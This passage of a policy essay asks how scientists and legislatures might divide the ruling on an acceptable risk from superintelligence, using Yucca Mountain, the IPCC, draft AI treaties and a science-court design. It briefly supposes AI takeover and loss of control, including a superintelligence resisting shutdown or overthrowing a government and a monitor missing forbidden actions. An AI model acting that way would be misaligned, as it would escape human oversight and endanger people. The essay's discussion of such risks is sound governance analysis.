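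The National Academy of Sciences committee declined to recommend an acceptable level of risk. It called this a question of public policy and said it had "no particular authority or expertise" for judging the proper social decision, which combines the argument from legitimacy with the argument from competence. The report also takes no position on whether the country should go ahead with a repository at that time, and the committee's members disagreed about how urgent a repository was.

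The committee did, however, suggest that the EPA begin its deliberations with an annual risk between 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) and 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) for the people most exposed. Over a 70-year life, that is a risk of between about 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 14,000. The committee took the range from limits that regulators already used. For example, the EPA's rule for other repositories allowed a lifetime risk of 5 in 10,000, or about 7 in a million a year.

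Collecting existing limits is a factual task, but calling them a "reasonable starting point" is partly a judgment about which limits to follow. The committee set aside the limits for radon in homes and for waste from uranium mills. In its table, the annual risk at the indoor radon limit is 4 in 10,000, 40 times the top of the committee's range. There may be good reasons to treat naturally occurring radon in a house differently from buried waste, but they are policy reasons.

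An academy could not easily copy this method for superintelligence. Radiation agencies around the world had converged on similar limits after decades of experience. Proposed limits on extinction risk range from Bostrom's 97% to far below one in a trillion, so an academy that offered a narrow range as a starting point would already have made most of the decision.

### The time horizon and the court

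The committee made a stronger recommendation about how long the standard should apply. The EPA's existing rule for other repositories covered 10,000 years. The committee found "no scientific basis" for stopping there, because the greatest danger might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years later, once the containers had failed and groundwater had carried waste out of the repository. It judged the mountain's geology stable enough for scientists to assess the repository's performance over about a million years, and recommended that regulators test compliance at the time of greatest risk within that period.

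Fri considered this a rare case in which science nearly settled a regulatory question. He added that it rested on expert judgment rather than tests of a hypothesis, so other experts might disagree. The committee also noted that the choice of period had "policy aspects that we have not addressed". A government might, for instance, use one time limit for all long-lived toxic waste, and geological evidence could not show that choice to be wrong.

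In 2001 the EPA chose 10,000 years anyway. For that period, it limited the dose to someone living near the site to 15 millirem a year. The average American then received about 360 millirem a year from all sources. Operators would have to calculate doses after the 10,000 years but not keep them below any limit. The agency thought a much longer period was "not practical for regulatory decisionmaking". The Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, agreed. Nevada wanted the academy's period and sued.

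The D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year limit in July 2004 because it was not consistent with the academy's recommendations. According to Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain* (2004), the judges said the agency had "unabashedly" ignored the academy's report. Congress had required consistency, so the academy's view prevailed in law even though its committee had left the policy side of the question open. If a statute made an academy's findings on superintelligence binding, a cautious remark in its report might decide a matter its members had meant to leave to others.

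In its revised rule, the EPA (2008) kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and allowed 100 millirem a year from then until one million years. The committee had estimated that each sievert of radiation (100,000 millirem) gives a person a 5% chance of fatal cancer. At that rate, 15 millirem a year carries an annual risk of 7.5 in a million, which is within the committee's suggested range, and 100 millirem carries a risk of 50 in a million, five times the top of that range. The agency accepted the academy's time period but chose a level for the distant future that the committee had not suggested. It also gave later generations less protection than earlier ones, a choice the committee had called a matter for social judgment.

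### The dissent over whom to protect

A limit on risk can't be applied until someone specifies whose risk to calculate. The committee recommended protecting the average member of a "critical group", a small set of people with similar habits who face the highest risk. But nobody knows who will live near Yucca Mountain in 100,000 years. The committee thought science could not settle this and asked the EPA to choose the assumptions through a public process. It did not want the license applicant to choose them, because people would suspect the applicant of picking whatever gave the desired result. People would have the same suspicion about an AI company that chose the scenarios for its own safety assessment.

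The committee described two methods as possible starting points. In one, analysts would use data on where and how people farm to estimate how likely future farmers were to live above the contaminated water. In the other, they would assume a subsistence farmer who drew water near the point of highest contamination, drank it, and grew all his food with it.

Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, thought the subsistence farmer was the only acceptable basis for the standard. Pigford (1995), in *EPA Yucca Mountain Standards Appendix*, argued that if regulators protected the farmer, everyone else would be safe too. He pointed out that waste projects in Britain, Sweden, Switzerland and other countries used similar assumptions. Analysts who used the other method would have to extrapolate from an arbitrarily chosen population, and the method's supporters had suggested Las Vegas. Pigford thought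 it unreasonable to assume that no subsistence farmer would live near Yucca Mountain at any time over thousands of generations.

In an interview reported in *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain Health* (1995), he said early studies had put the farmer's dose at about 1,000 millirem a year, which he equated with a 1-in-30 lifetime chance of developing cancer. He also estimated that the majority's approach would allow about 3,000 times as much radioactivity to escape. Fri replied that the real issue was whether to assume someone would drill a well exactly where contamination was worst, and that over such long periods people could devise scenarios to make the project pass or fail.

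In Pigford's figures, the farmer receives 1,000 millirem a year, which is an annual risk of about 1 in 2,000 by the committee's conversion. If doses rise in proportion to the amount released, the same leak would give an average member of the majority's group a risk of about 1 in 6 million. At every level in the committee's range, the repository would fail if regulators protected the farmer and pass if they protected the group. Fri considered the disputed assumptions fairly narrow, but on Pigford's estimate the choice of whom to protect mattered far more than the choice of a level within the committee's tenfold range.

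The committee was not quite consistent about its role. In the preface, Fri wrote that the members other than Pigford had followed their practice of taking no position on policy. But in the main text, a "substantial majority" favored the method based on farming data and thought the EPA should propose something like it. Preferring one method seems to require a view on how cautious to be. An academy that left the acceptable level of superintelligence risk to a legislature could influence the result in the same way, by deciding how reckless to assume the developer would be.

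### Shrader-Frechette's critique

In *Academy Recommendations on the Proposed Yucca Mountain Waste Repository*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1997) praised the committee for refusing to set an acceptable level of risk and asking for public rulemaking. She also welcomed its rejection of the 10,000-year limit, but she thought it had made policy elsewhere without admitting it.

Shrader-Frechette's main example was the committee's recommendation to limit only risk, not dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, preferred to limit both. Inspectors can usually measure a dose, but a risk always has to be calculated, and the calculation becomes more subjective over longer periods. She imagined officials responding to a public outcry over a leak by recalculating the risk and finding that it had been very low. She concluded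 that choosing a risk-only standard was "itself already a policy decision".

Fri's own account largely supports her. The committee favored a limit on risk because it would stay the same even if scientists later found that a given dose did more harm than they had thought. Fri conceded that science did not dictate this preference, which came from a belief that reopening such a controversial standard would be socially and politically undesirable.

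The committee also found no scientific basis for requiring operators to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", a long-standing principle of radiation protection. It argued that a repository's designers had few technical alternatives. Shrader-Frechette replied that they could still choose, for example, between single-walled and double-walled containers. A policy can also be good without having a scientific basis. A government can require extra caution because it values caution, much as it can set a speed limit at a round number. If an academy reports that a restriction on superintelligence has no scientific basis, legislators could easily mistake this for a scientific argument against the restriction.

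Shrader-Frechette also had doubts about the science. In 1992, fourteen reviewers for the Department of Energy had unanimously concluded that many aspects of the site, including its future geological activity, were poorly suited to quantitative risk assessment. The committee expressed confidence in million-year assessments without discussing the reviewers' report. Shrader-Frechette accepted that the two positions might be compatible, but wanted the committee to explain how. She also noted that the committee had only one physician and one public health specialist among its 15 members, most of whom came from physics and engineering. If she was right that these fields approach safety differently, the choice of members affected the policy judgments as well as the scientific ones.

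The ICRP complicates both arguments against academies. It is a body of experts, yet it recommends that members of the public receive no more than 100 millirem a year from most artificial sources, and governments have widely adopted that limit. By the committee's conversion, this means accepting an annual risk of about 1 in 20,000. So experts can propose an acceptable level of risk that countries find useful. But governments could have refused to adopt the limit. The ICRP could also compare it with natural radiation, which people had always lived with, and there is no such baseline for superintelligence.

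### "Dangerous" climate change

In the 1992 climate treaty, governments agreed to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. They did not define "dangerous", which left climate scientists with a word much like "safe". The IPCC might have seemed the natural body to define it as a temperature.

In its 2001 synthesis report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change declined to say how much warming is dangerous. It stated that science could supply essential evidence, but that the decision was a value judgment for social and political processes. The panel grouped the evidence under five "reasons for concern", including damage to unique ecosystems, extreme weather and the uneven distribution of harm between rich and poor, and showed how each grew worse with warming. A low-lying island state that cared most about its survival could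 then reach a different answer from a large, cold country that looked only at total economic damage.

Governments eventually set numerical limits on warming. They adopted a goal of 2°C in 2010, and in Paris in 2015 they agreed to stay well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C. They also asked the IPCC to examine 1.5°C, and its 2018 report found that 70% to 90% of warm-water coral reefs would be lost at that level and more than 99% at 2°C. The scientists described what each limit would mean without choosing between them. Experts still influenced the choice, since the economist William Nordhaus had discussed a 2°C threshold in the 1970s and German government advisers had recommended one in 1995.

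The IPCC had a better claim to decide than an academy would have. Its member governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so it answers to elected officials in a way that a national academy does not. If even the IPCC left governments to decide what was "dangerous", an academy has less reason to decide for them what is "safe". But governments took 18 years to agree on a temperature, and the planet kept warming in the meantime. A similar delay would be less harmful under a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would hold until they agreed, though people who wanted its benefits would have to go without them until then.

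### The mandates of AI science panels

The two main international scientific assessments of AI follow the IPCC's example. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, summarizes research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and states that it does not recommend policies. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The two roles are compatible because he signed the statement as an individual, and his job as chair is to report the evidence on behalf of a large group with differing views.

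The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its mandate excludes military uses. The resolution calls for an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but declaring that risk acceptable would exceed its mandate.

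These mandates support the two arguments less strongly than the Yucca Mountain report does. The Yucca committee gave its own reasons for declining to set a level, as did the collider physicists when they stopped judging what risk was acceptable. But governments set the terms of the AI panels, and may simply have wanted to keep the power to decide. The mandates do show what governments will currently accept from scientists, which matters to anyone who hopes governments would obey an academy's ruling.

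### Democratic input into the study of extinction

At Yucca Mountain, choosing whom to protect was a policy decision, as was setting the level of risk. Cremer and Kemp complain that similar choices are made in research on human extinction, and they want democratic input into more than the final decision.

They argue that a small group with unusual values has shaped the field. Bostrom, whose work did much to found it, defined an existential catastrophe to include any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible control over nature. By that definition, people could live in peace and equality for a billion years and still have suffered a catastrophe if their technology stopped advancing. A permanent ban on superintelligence might then count as a catastrophe. An academy that used this definition would be assessing a different risk from one that counted only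 deaths.

Cremer and Kemp recommend studying what could cause extinction separately from the ethics of how bad extinction would be and which futures are worth having. This resembles the Red Book's distinction, and they likewise accept that risk analysis will always depend partly on values. They want researchers with more varied beliefs and backgrounds, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on proposed policies, which would then need the wider public's approval.

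Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for including the public. First, the future of the species belongs to everyone, so excluding people's views requires a compelling justification. Second, diverse groups make better judgments. They cite a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group outperforms a group of the best individual problem solvers. Third, voters act as a safeguard because they are unlikely to tolerate policies that could kill them. Cremer and Kemp note that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war, and that citizens often become more willing to act on climate change after studying it together.

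The theorem is the weakest part of the case. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that it has little mathematical content and does not support the social conclusions people draw from it. It also assumes that group members agree on which solutions are better, but people choosing an acceptable level of extinction risk disagree about that. Diversity may still help a committee notice an overlooked way of losing control of a superintelligence, since people with different training look for different problems.

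The claim about voters is stronger, but voters would protect some people better than others. They have good reason to reject a policy that might kill them, and less reason to reject one whose dangers fall on foreigners or on people not yet born. In Bostrom's calculations, those with few years left have the most to gain from an early launch, so an electorate with many old or sick people might accept a high risk for the sake of a cure. Critics can also object that the public is too cautious, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge many experts do about genetically modified crops and nuclear power. If the critics are right, voters might keep a ban long after the danger had become small.

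Neither objection gives academicians a better claim to choose the level, since they have their own ages, illnesses and nationalities. In an assessment, citizens can reasonably help decide which outcomes count as catastrophic, whose risk to calculate and how much caution to build into the assumptions. But a vote cannot settle whether a shutdown command would work on a superintelligence, because that does not depend on how many people believe it would.

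## Ways to divide the ruling between scientists and public authorities

If scientists estimate the risk and public authorities decide how much to accept, a law or treaty has to settle who does what and in what order. A legislature could set a limit for an academy to apply, or ask the academy to report on several possible limits. Analysts could work with the people at risk throughout the assessment. A regulator could weigh risks and benefits together, or a court of scientists could rule only on disputed facts.

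### Who would lift the ban under current proposals

Lennart Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that writers on AI treaties have paid little attention to how a ban would end. Finke examined older weapons and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement. None contained criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly covered how a country could leave before the treaty had achieved its aim.

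The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and it has no end date. A technical body can propose a different limit, but the United States and China, the first members of the governing council, can each veto the change. They can amend the treaty only if both agree. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a record of solving AI alignment problems over several years and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They leave the details open, and under their articles on governance and amendment, nobody is responsible for certifying that consensus. Either government could therefore keep the ban even if every scientist thought superintelligence safe, and the two together could lift it against all scientific advice.

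Finke would instead limit the agreement to five years. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, and the conditions would need the countries' approval. Finke does not want the organization to decide alone, because it might choose conditions that were too lax or too strict. If the countries could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The restrictions might therefore end because governments were deadlocked, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would keep restrictions in place while scientists disagreed.

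Finke also considers the questions that countries might put to a council of experts. The council could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the restrictions. But a government might be more or less cautious than the council, or more worried about unemployment, and countries that expected to disagree with the council might refuse to sign. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, such as proving mathematically that a system will stay within certain bounds. That would be easier to check, but somebody would first have to decide that solving those problems was enough.

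### A limit fixed in advance

Under this design, the legislature first defines the catastrophe it wants to prevent, the highest probability it will accept and how confident the academy must be. The academy then publishes the assumptions it will use where evidence is missing, estimates the risk and reports whether the result meets the legal test. The law also specifies what follows a favorable report, such as lifting the ban automatically or sending the question back to the legislature for a vote.

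In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke calls an expert in this position a "science arbiter", someone who answers a decision-maker's questions when the methods of science can address them. His examples include committees of national academies, so the role would be familiar to an academy.

The main difficulty is that the legislature has to choose a limit before it knows what it will entail. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, argue that people can judge a policy goal only by the practical consequences of pursuing it. They imagine governments trying to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, partly by using energy from crops. If the crops took up so much land that food supplies suffered, governments might reasonably reconsider the 2°C goal itself. Similarly, a legislature might unintentionally make the ban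 permanent by demanding 99% confidence that the risk is below one in a million, and learn only later that no feasible research could provide that confidence.

The legislature could correct such a mistake by changing the limit through the same public procedure it used to set it. The large advantage of a fixed limit is that, until the legislature changes it, neither the academy nor a company with a fortune at stake could adjust the standard to suit a particular system.

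### Findings for several limits

Alternatively, the academy could estimate the risk under several policies, such as keeping the ban, allowing one supervised project, or letting companies compete. It would report which risk limits each policy met, and the policy's benefits and side effects. It might find, for example, that a supervised project would meet a limit of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000, and that open competition would meet neither. The legislature would then decide how much risk to accept by choosing a policy.

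An academy that did this would be what Pielke calls an "honest broker of policy alternatives". He compares the role to a travel website, which shows people the available trips and leaves the choice to them. *Devaluing Science* (Adler 2007) quotes the definition from Pielke's book, in which the broker widens or clarifies the options and decision-makers narrow them by their own values. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* explains that Pielke thinks scientists can be either honest brokers or open advocates when uncertainty is high and people disagree about values. Superintelligence meets both conditions unless a legislature has already settled the dispute about values by fixing a limit.

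Edenhofer and Kowarsch compare policy assessment to mapmaking. Researchers and affected groups would work out the consequences of each policy, including its effects on other goals, and lawmakers could revise their aims as they learned more. The IPCC's working group on limiting warming already does this to some extent.

An academy that maps out policies still decides which ones to include. If it compared only a permanent ban with an unregulated race, the ban might look like the obvious choice, but adding a supervised project could change many people's minds. Pielke warns about "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if it were science, and a biased list of options would be an easy way to do that. He also thinks committees make better brokers than individuals, since one person can rarely see an issue from every perspective. The academy could reduce the danger of bias by letting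 legislators and critics on each side add policies before the work began. But every extra policy would need its own estimate, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that even the ordinary version of this work is arduous.

### Repeated exchange with the people at risk

The academies' 1996 report *Understanding Risk* recommends an "analytic-deliberative" process, in which scientists, officials and affected citizens work together from the start. They would first agree on the problem to study, then choose which policies and outcomes to compare, gather information and combine it into an account of the risk. They could return to an earlier step whenever they learned something that changed the question. The committee that wrote the report had found that people make judgments at every step, and that poor judgments could distort the assessment and cause mistrust before anyone calculated a probability.

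In an assessment of superintelligence, citizens might ask the analysts to count a permanent loss of self-government as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The analysts would work out how this changed the risk estimate and which safeguards would reduce the added risk. The citizens might then decide they cared more about one safeguard than another and ask for a new comparison. The public authority would finally receive the estimate and a record of the participants' remaining disagreements.

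The process is slow and expensive, and the evidence for it is thin. The committee acknowledged legitimate concerns about whether the process was practical. It also conceded that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples and that there was no clear definition of success. Bradbury (1998), in *Expanding the Rationale for Analysis and Deliberation*, thought it fair to criticize the committee for not fully explaining how involving citizens improves the science. Superintelligence raises a further problem because it affects everyone alive, and no meeting could represent 8 billion people well.

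To limit costs, the committee proposed matching the process to the decision, so that officials would not hold months of meetings about a minor hazard. A decision about superintelligence could justify a very expensive process. Bradbury's point is also less damaging than it seems, because citizens have a claim to help decide which outcomes count as catastrophic, even if their involvement doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

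### A licensing body

In his debate with Dean Ball, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark described a regulator, modeled on the FDA, that would make both the scientific and the political judgment. Lawmakers would name the harms that society will not accept, and regulators would classify AI systems by how dangerous they might plausibly be. A translation program would face few requirements, while the developer of a very powerful system would have to show, with numbers, that it could keep the system under control. Independent experts would compare the harms with the benefits and either approve the system or require better evidence from the company.

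Tegmark thinks such a law would not need to define superintelligence. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. A law against drugs that damage limbs would not stop a drug that damages kidneys, so regulators ask companies to measure all side effects.

Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check specific claims about a plane's parts, such as the materials in a turbine, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent claims would be for a general AI system. Ball also expected the regulator's mandate to grow until it covered job losses, which would let established industries block technology that threatened them. He thought early rules would lock in early assumptions. He argued that the FDA, which built its system around trials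 in large groups of patients, now struggles with treatments designed for one person's cancer.

Tegmark answered the complaint about proof by saying that regulators could ask for a probability. He said that before a company may start building a reactor, it has to calculate that the risk of meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. He would be happy to limit the mandate at first to one requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government, and leave the rest to later political debate. He agreed with Ball that societies have usually learned to regulate technology from its accidents, but argued that this stops working when a single accident could leave no chance to learn from it.

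The reactor comparison is weaker than Tegmark suggests, because AI developers have no component failure rates to combine. His single requirement does answer the worry about job losses. But a body with a mandate that narrow could not also make the judgment of overall benefit he wants, because it would no longer weigh benefits against harms. It would do much the same work as an academy with a fixed limit.

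Ball and Tegmark disagreed less than the debate's title suggests. Ball accepted that lawsuits deal poorly with catastrophes, since the damages could exceed everything a company owns. He also said he would support using specific tests for the dangers researchers fear, if the pass mark were reasonable, and he expected companies to run them without a law. But Tegmark would make companies wait until such tests exist, while Ball would let them continue.

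### A science court

*Science Court Experiment* (1976) sets out the procedure for Arthur Kantrowitz's science court, which would rule only on facts. Organizers choose a policy dispute and reduce it to questions of fact. An advocate for each side submits factual statements, which the other side may challenge. Unchallenged statements become part of the result. The advocates argue over the rest in public before a neutral referee and a panel of scientists from neighboring fields, and the panel gives its opinions on the challenged statements.

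In a hearing on superintelligence, both sides might accept that a monitoring program missed 3% of forbidden actions in tests. They would probably dispute whether it would do as well against a far more capable system. Judges from outside the field would be less likely to have money or reputation at stake, but they would also know less about it.

A scientist who took part in a later science court reported coming away "much discouraged" and complained that it was litigious and adversarial, in a letter published in The Scientist as *Science Court*. The Federation of American Scientists had organized the court to inform the World Bank about a policy on global warming. Advocates who want to win have little reason to volunteer the weaknesses in their own case. The judges would also have to decide how much proof a challenged statement needs, which depends on how bad a mistake would be.

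But a hostile expert might find a flaw that a friendly committee would miss. Even if nobody trusted the judges, legislators could use the list of unchallenged statements to see how much the two sides agree on. A science court could therefore work better as one stage of another design than as a way to decide the whole question.

### One panel under all five designs

Suppose a panel of ten experts assesses a plan for one supervised superintelligence project. Two members put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, two at 1 in 1,000, four at 1 in 100 and two at 1 in 10. In this example, the legislature's fixed limit requires 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 1,000. In the science court, the members with the highest and lowest estimates argue the two sides before outside judges.

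| Design | What the report would say | Value judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | "Six of our ten members put the chance above 1 in 1,000. We are not 95% confident that it is below that limit, so the project fails the legal test." | How cautious to be where evidence is missing |
| Several limits | "Two members' estimates meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, four meet 1 in 1,000 and eight meet 1 in 100. Whether the project is acceptable depends on which limit the legislature adopts and how much agreement it wants." | Which policies and limits to compare |
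| Repeated exchange | "Our estimates for human extinction run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Citizens asked us to include a permanent loss of self-government, which raised the lowest estimate to 1 in 2,000. Participants still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk." | Whom to invite and which outcomes to count |
| Licensing body | "We cannot rule out a 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe, and the expected benefits do not justify that risk. We refuse the license, but the company may apply again with new evidence." | How to weigh benefits against a catastrophe |
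| Science court | "Both sides accept that the monitoring program missed 3% of forbidden actions in tests. The judges find no adequate evidence of how well it would work on a superintelligence. They take no position on the project." | Which questions to hear and how much proof to require |

If the law required a single figure, the panel would also have to choose how to combine its members' estimates. The middle estimate is 1%. The average is about 2.4%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the two members who said 10%. Under a 2% limit, the project would pass if the panel used the middle estimate but fail if it used the average. The average is the better guide to expected deaths if all ten members are equally credible, but it gives great influence to anyone with an extreme view. The legislature should therefore choose the method before it knows who is on the panel.

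### When the panel cannot bound the risk

The panel might conclude that it could not defend any numerical estimate of the risk. The ban would then stay in place under either a fixed limit or a licensing body, because nobody could show that the risk was small enough. The panel would need to explain whether experts had found a serious danger or had learned very little, because the public could not tell from the verdict alone.

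An academy reporting on several limits would have to say that it could not confirm any of them, but it could list the evidence it would need to do so. Discussion with citizens could not supply that evidence, though it could help a government decide whether to fund more research. A science court would probably find that neither side had proved its case. The outcome would then depend on who had the burden of proof, and the court would have no authority to decide that.

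Ball's objection is strongest here. If researchers can get the evidence only by building the system, demanding proof amounts to a permanent ban. A legislature could partly answer him by permitting specified experiments on weaker systems. If researchers still could not put an upper limit on the risk after those experiments, the legislature would have to choose openly between a ban with no foreseeable end and accepting a risk of unknown size.

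### When the limit changes after the estimate

Suppose the legislature set a limit of 1 in 1,000, the academy reported a risk of 1 in 500, and the legislature then raised the limit to 1 in 100. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would allow people to revise a goal once they understood its consequences, though raising the limit this way might look like cheating. A summary of their model, PIK's *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, likewise recommends reexamining a goal if the means of reaching it would do serious harm.

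Whether the legislature has a good reason to change the limit depends on what it learned. Under the rule for weighing gains against losses, the acceptable level of risk depends on how large the benefits are compared with the harm of a catastrophe, not on how likely the catastrophe is. Discovering that the risk is 1 in 500 is therefore no reason to change the limit, but discovering that superintelligence would probably cure many more diseases than expected could be. The same test applies to lawmakers who tighten the limit because a project has unexpectedly passed.

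A law could require the legislature to publish its reasons and wait several months before a new limit took effect. The academy would report that its estimate had not changed, so that nobody mistook a political decision for a scientific discovery. If the academy had reported on several limits from the start, the legislature would have no official limit to change, but it could still pick whichever one allowed the policy it already wanted. A licensing body could relax its standard from one case to the next with even less notice, unless it had to publish the level of risk it accepted each time. Changing the limit would not affect a science court's findings.

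### When academies in two countries disagree

A catastrophe in one country could kill people everywhere, so if each government followed its own academy, the most lenient academy would in effect decide for the world. Suppose superintelligence is in fact too dangerous, and ten national academies each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly calling it safe. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

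1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Requiring every academy to agree would almost eliminate that danger but make it more likely that safe superintelligence is blocked. If superintelligence is safe and each academy has a 5% chance of wrongly withholding its approval, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them blocks it. The vetoes in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also make a wrongly continued ban more likely, since either the United States or China could keep the restrictions. That is reasonable if a wrongly lifted ban would be much worse, but governments rather than academies would have to make that judgment.

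Before governments applied any such rule, they would need to know why the academies disagreed. Two academies with the same estimate could reach opposite verdicts because their legislatures had set different limits, and more research would not resolve that. If both had reported on the same list of limits, anyone could see whether their estimates differed. A joint panel or a science court could then examine the assumptions behind a scientific disagreement. Finke proposes starting earlier, with a survey of American and Chinese experts about which risks they see and which remedies look most promising. Finke expects many contradictory answers but thinks the survey might also reveal unnoticed agreement across borders.
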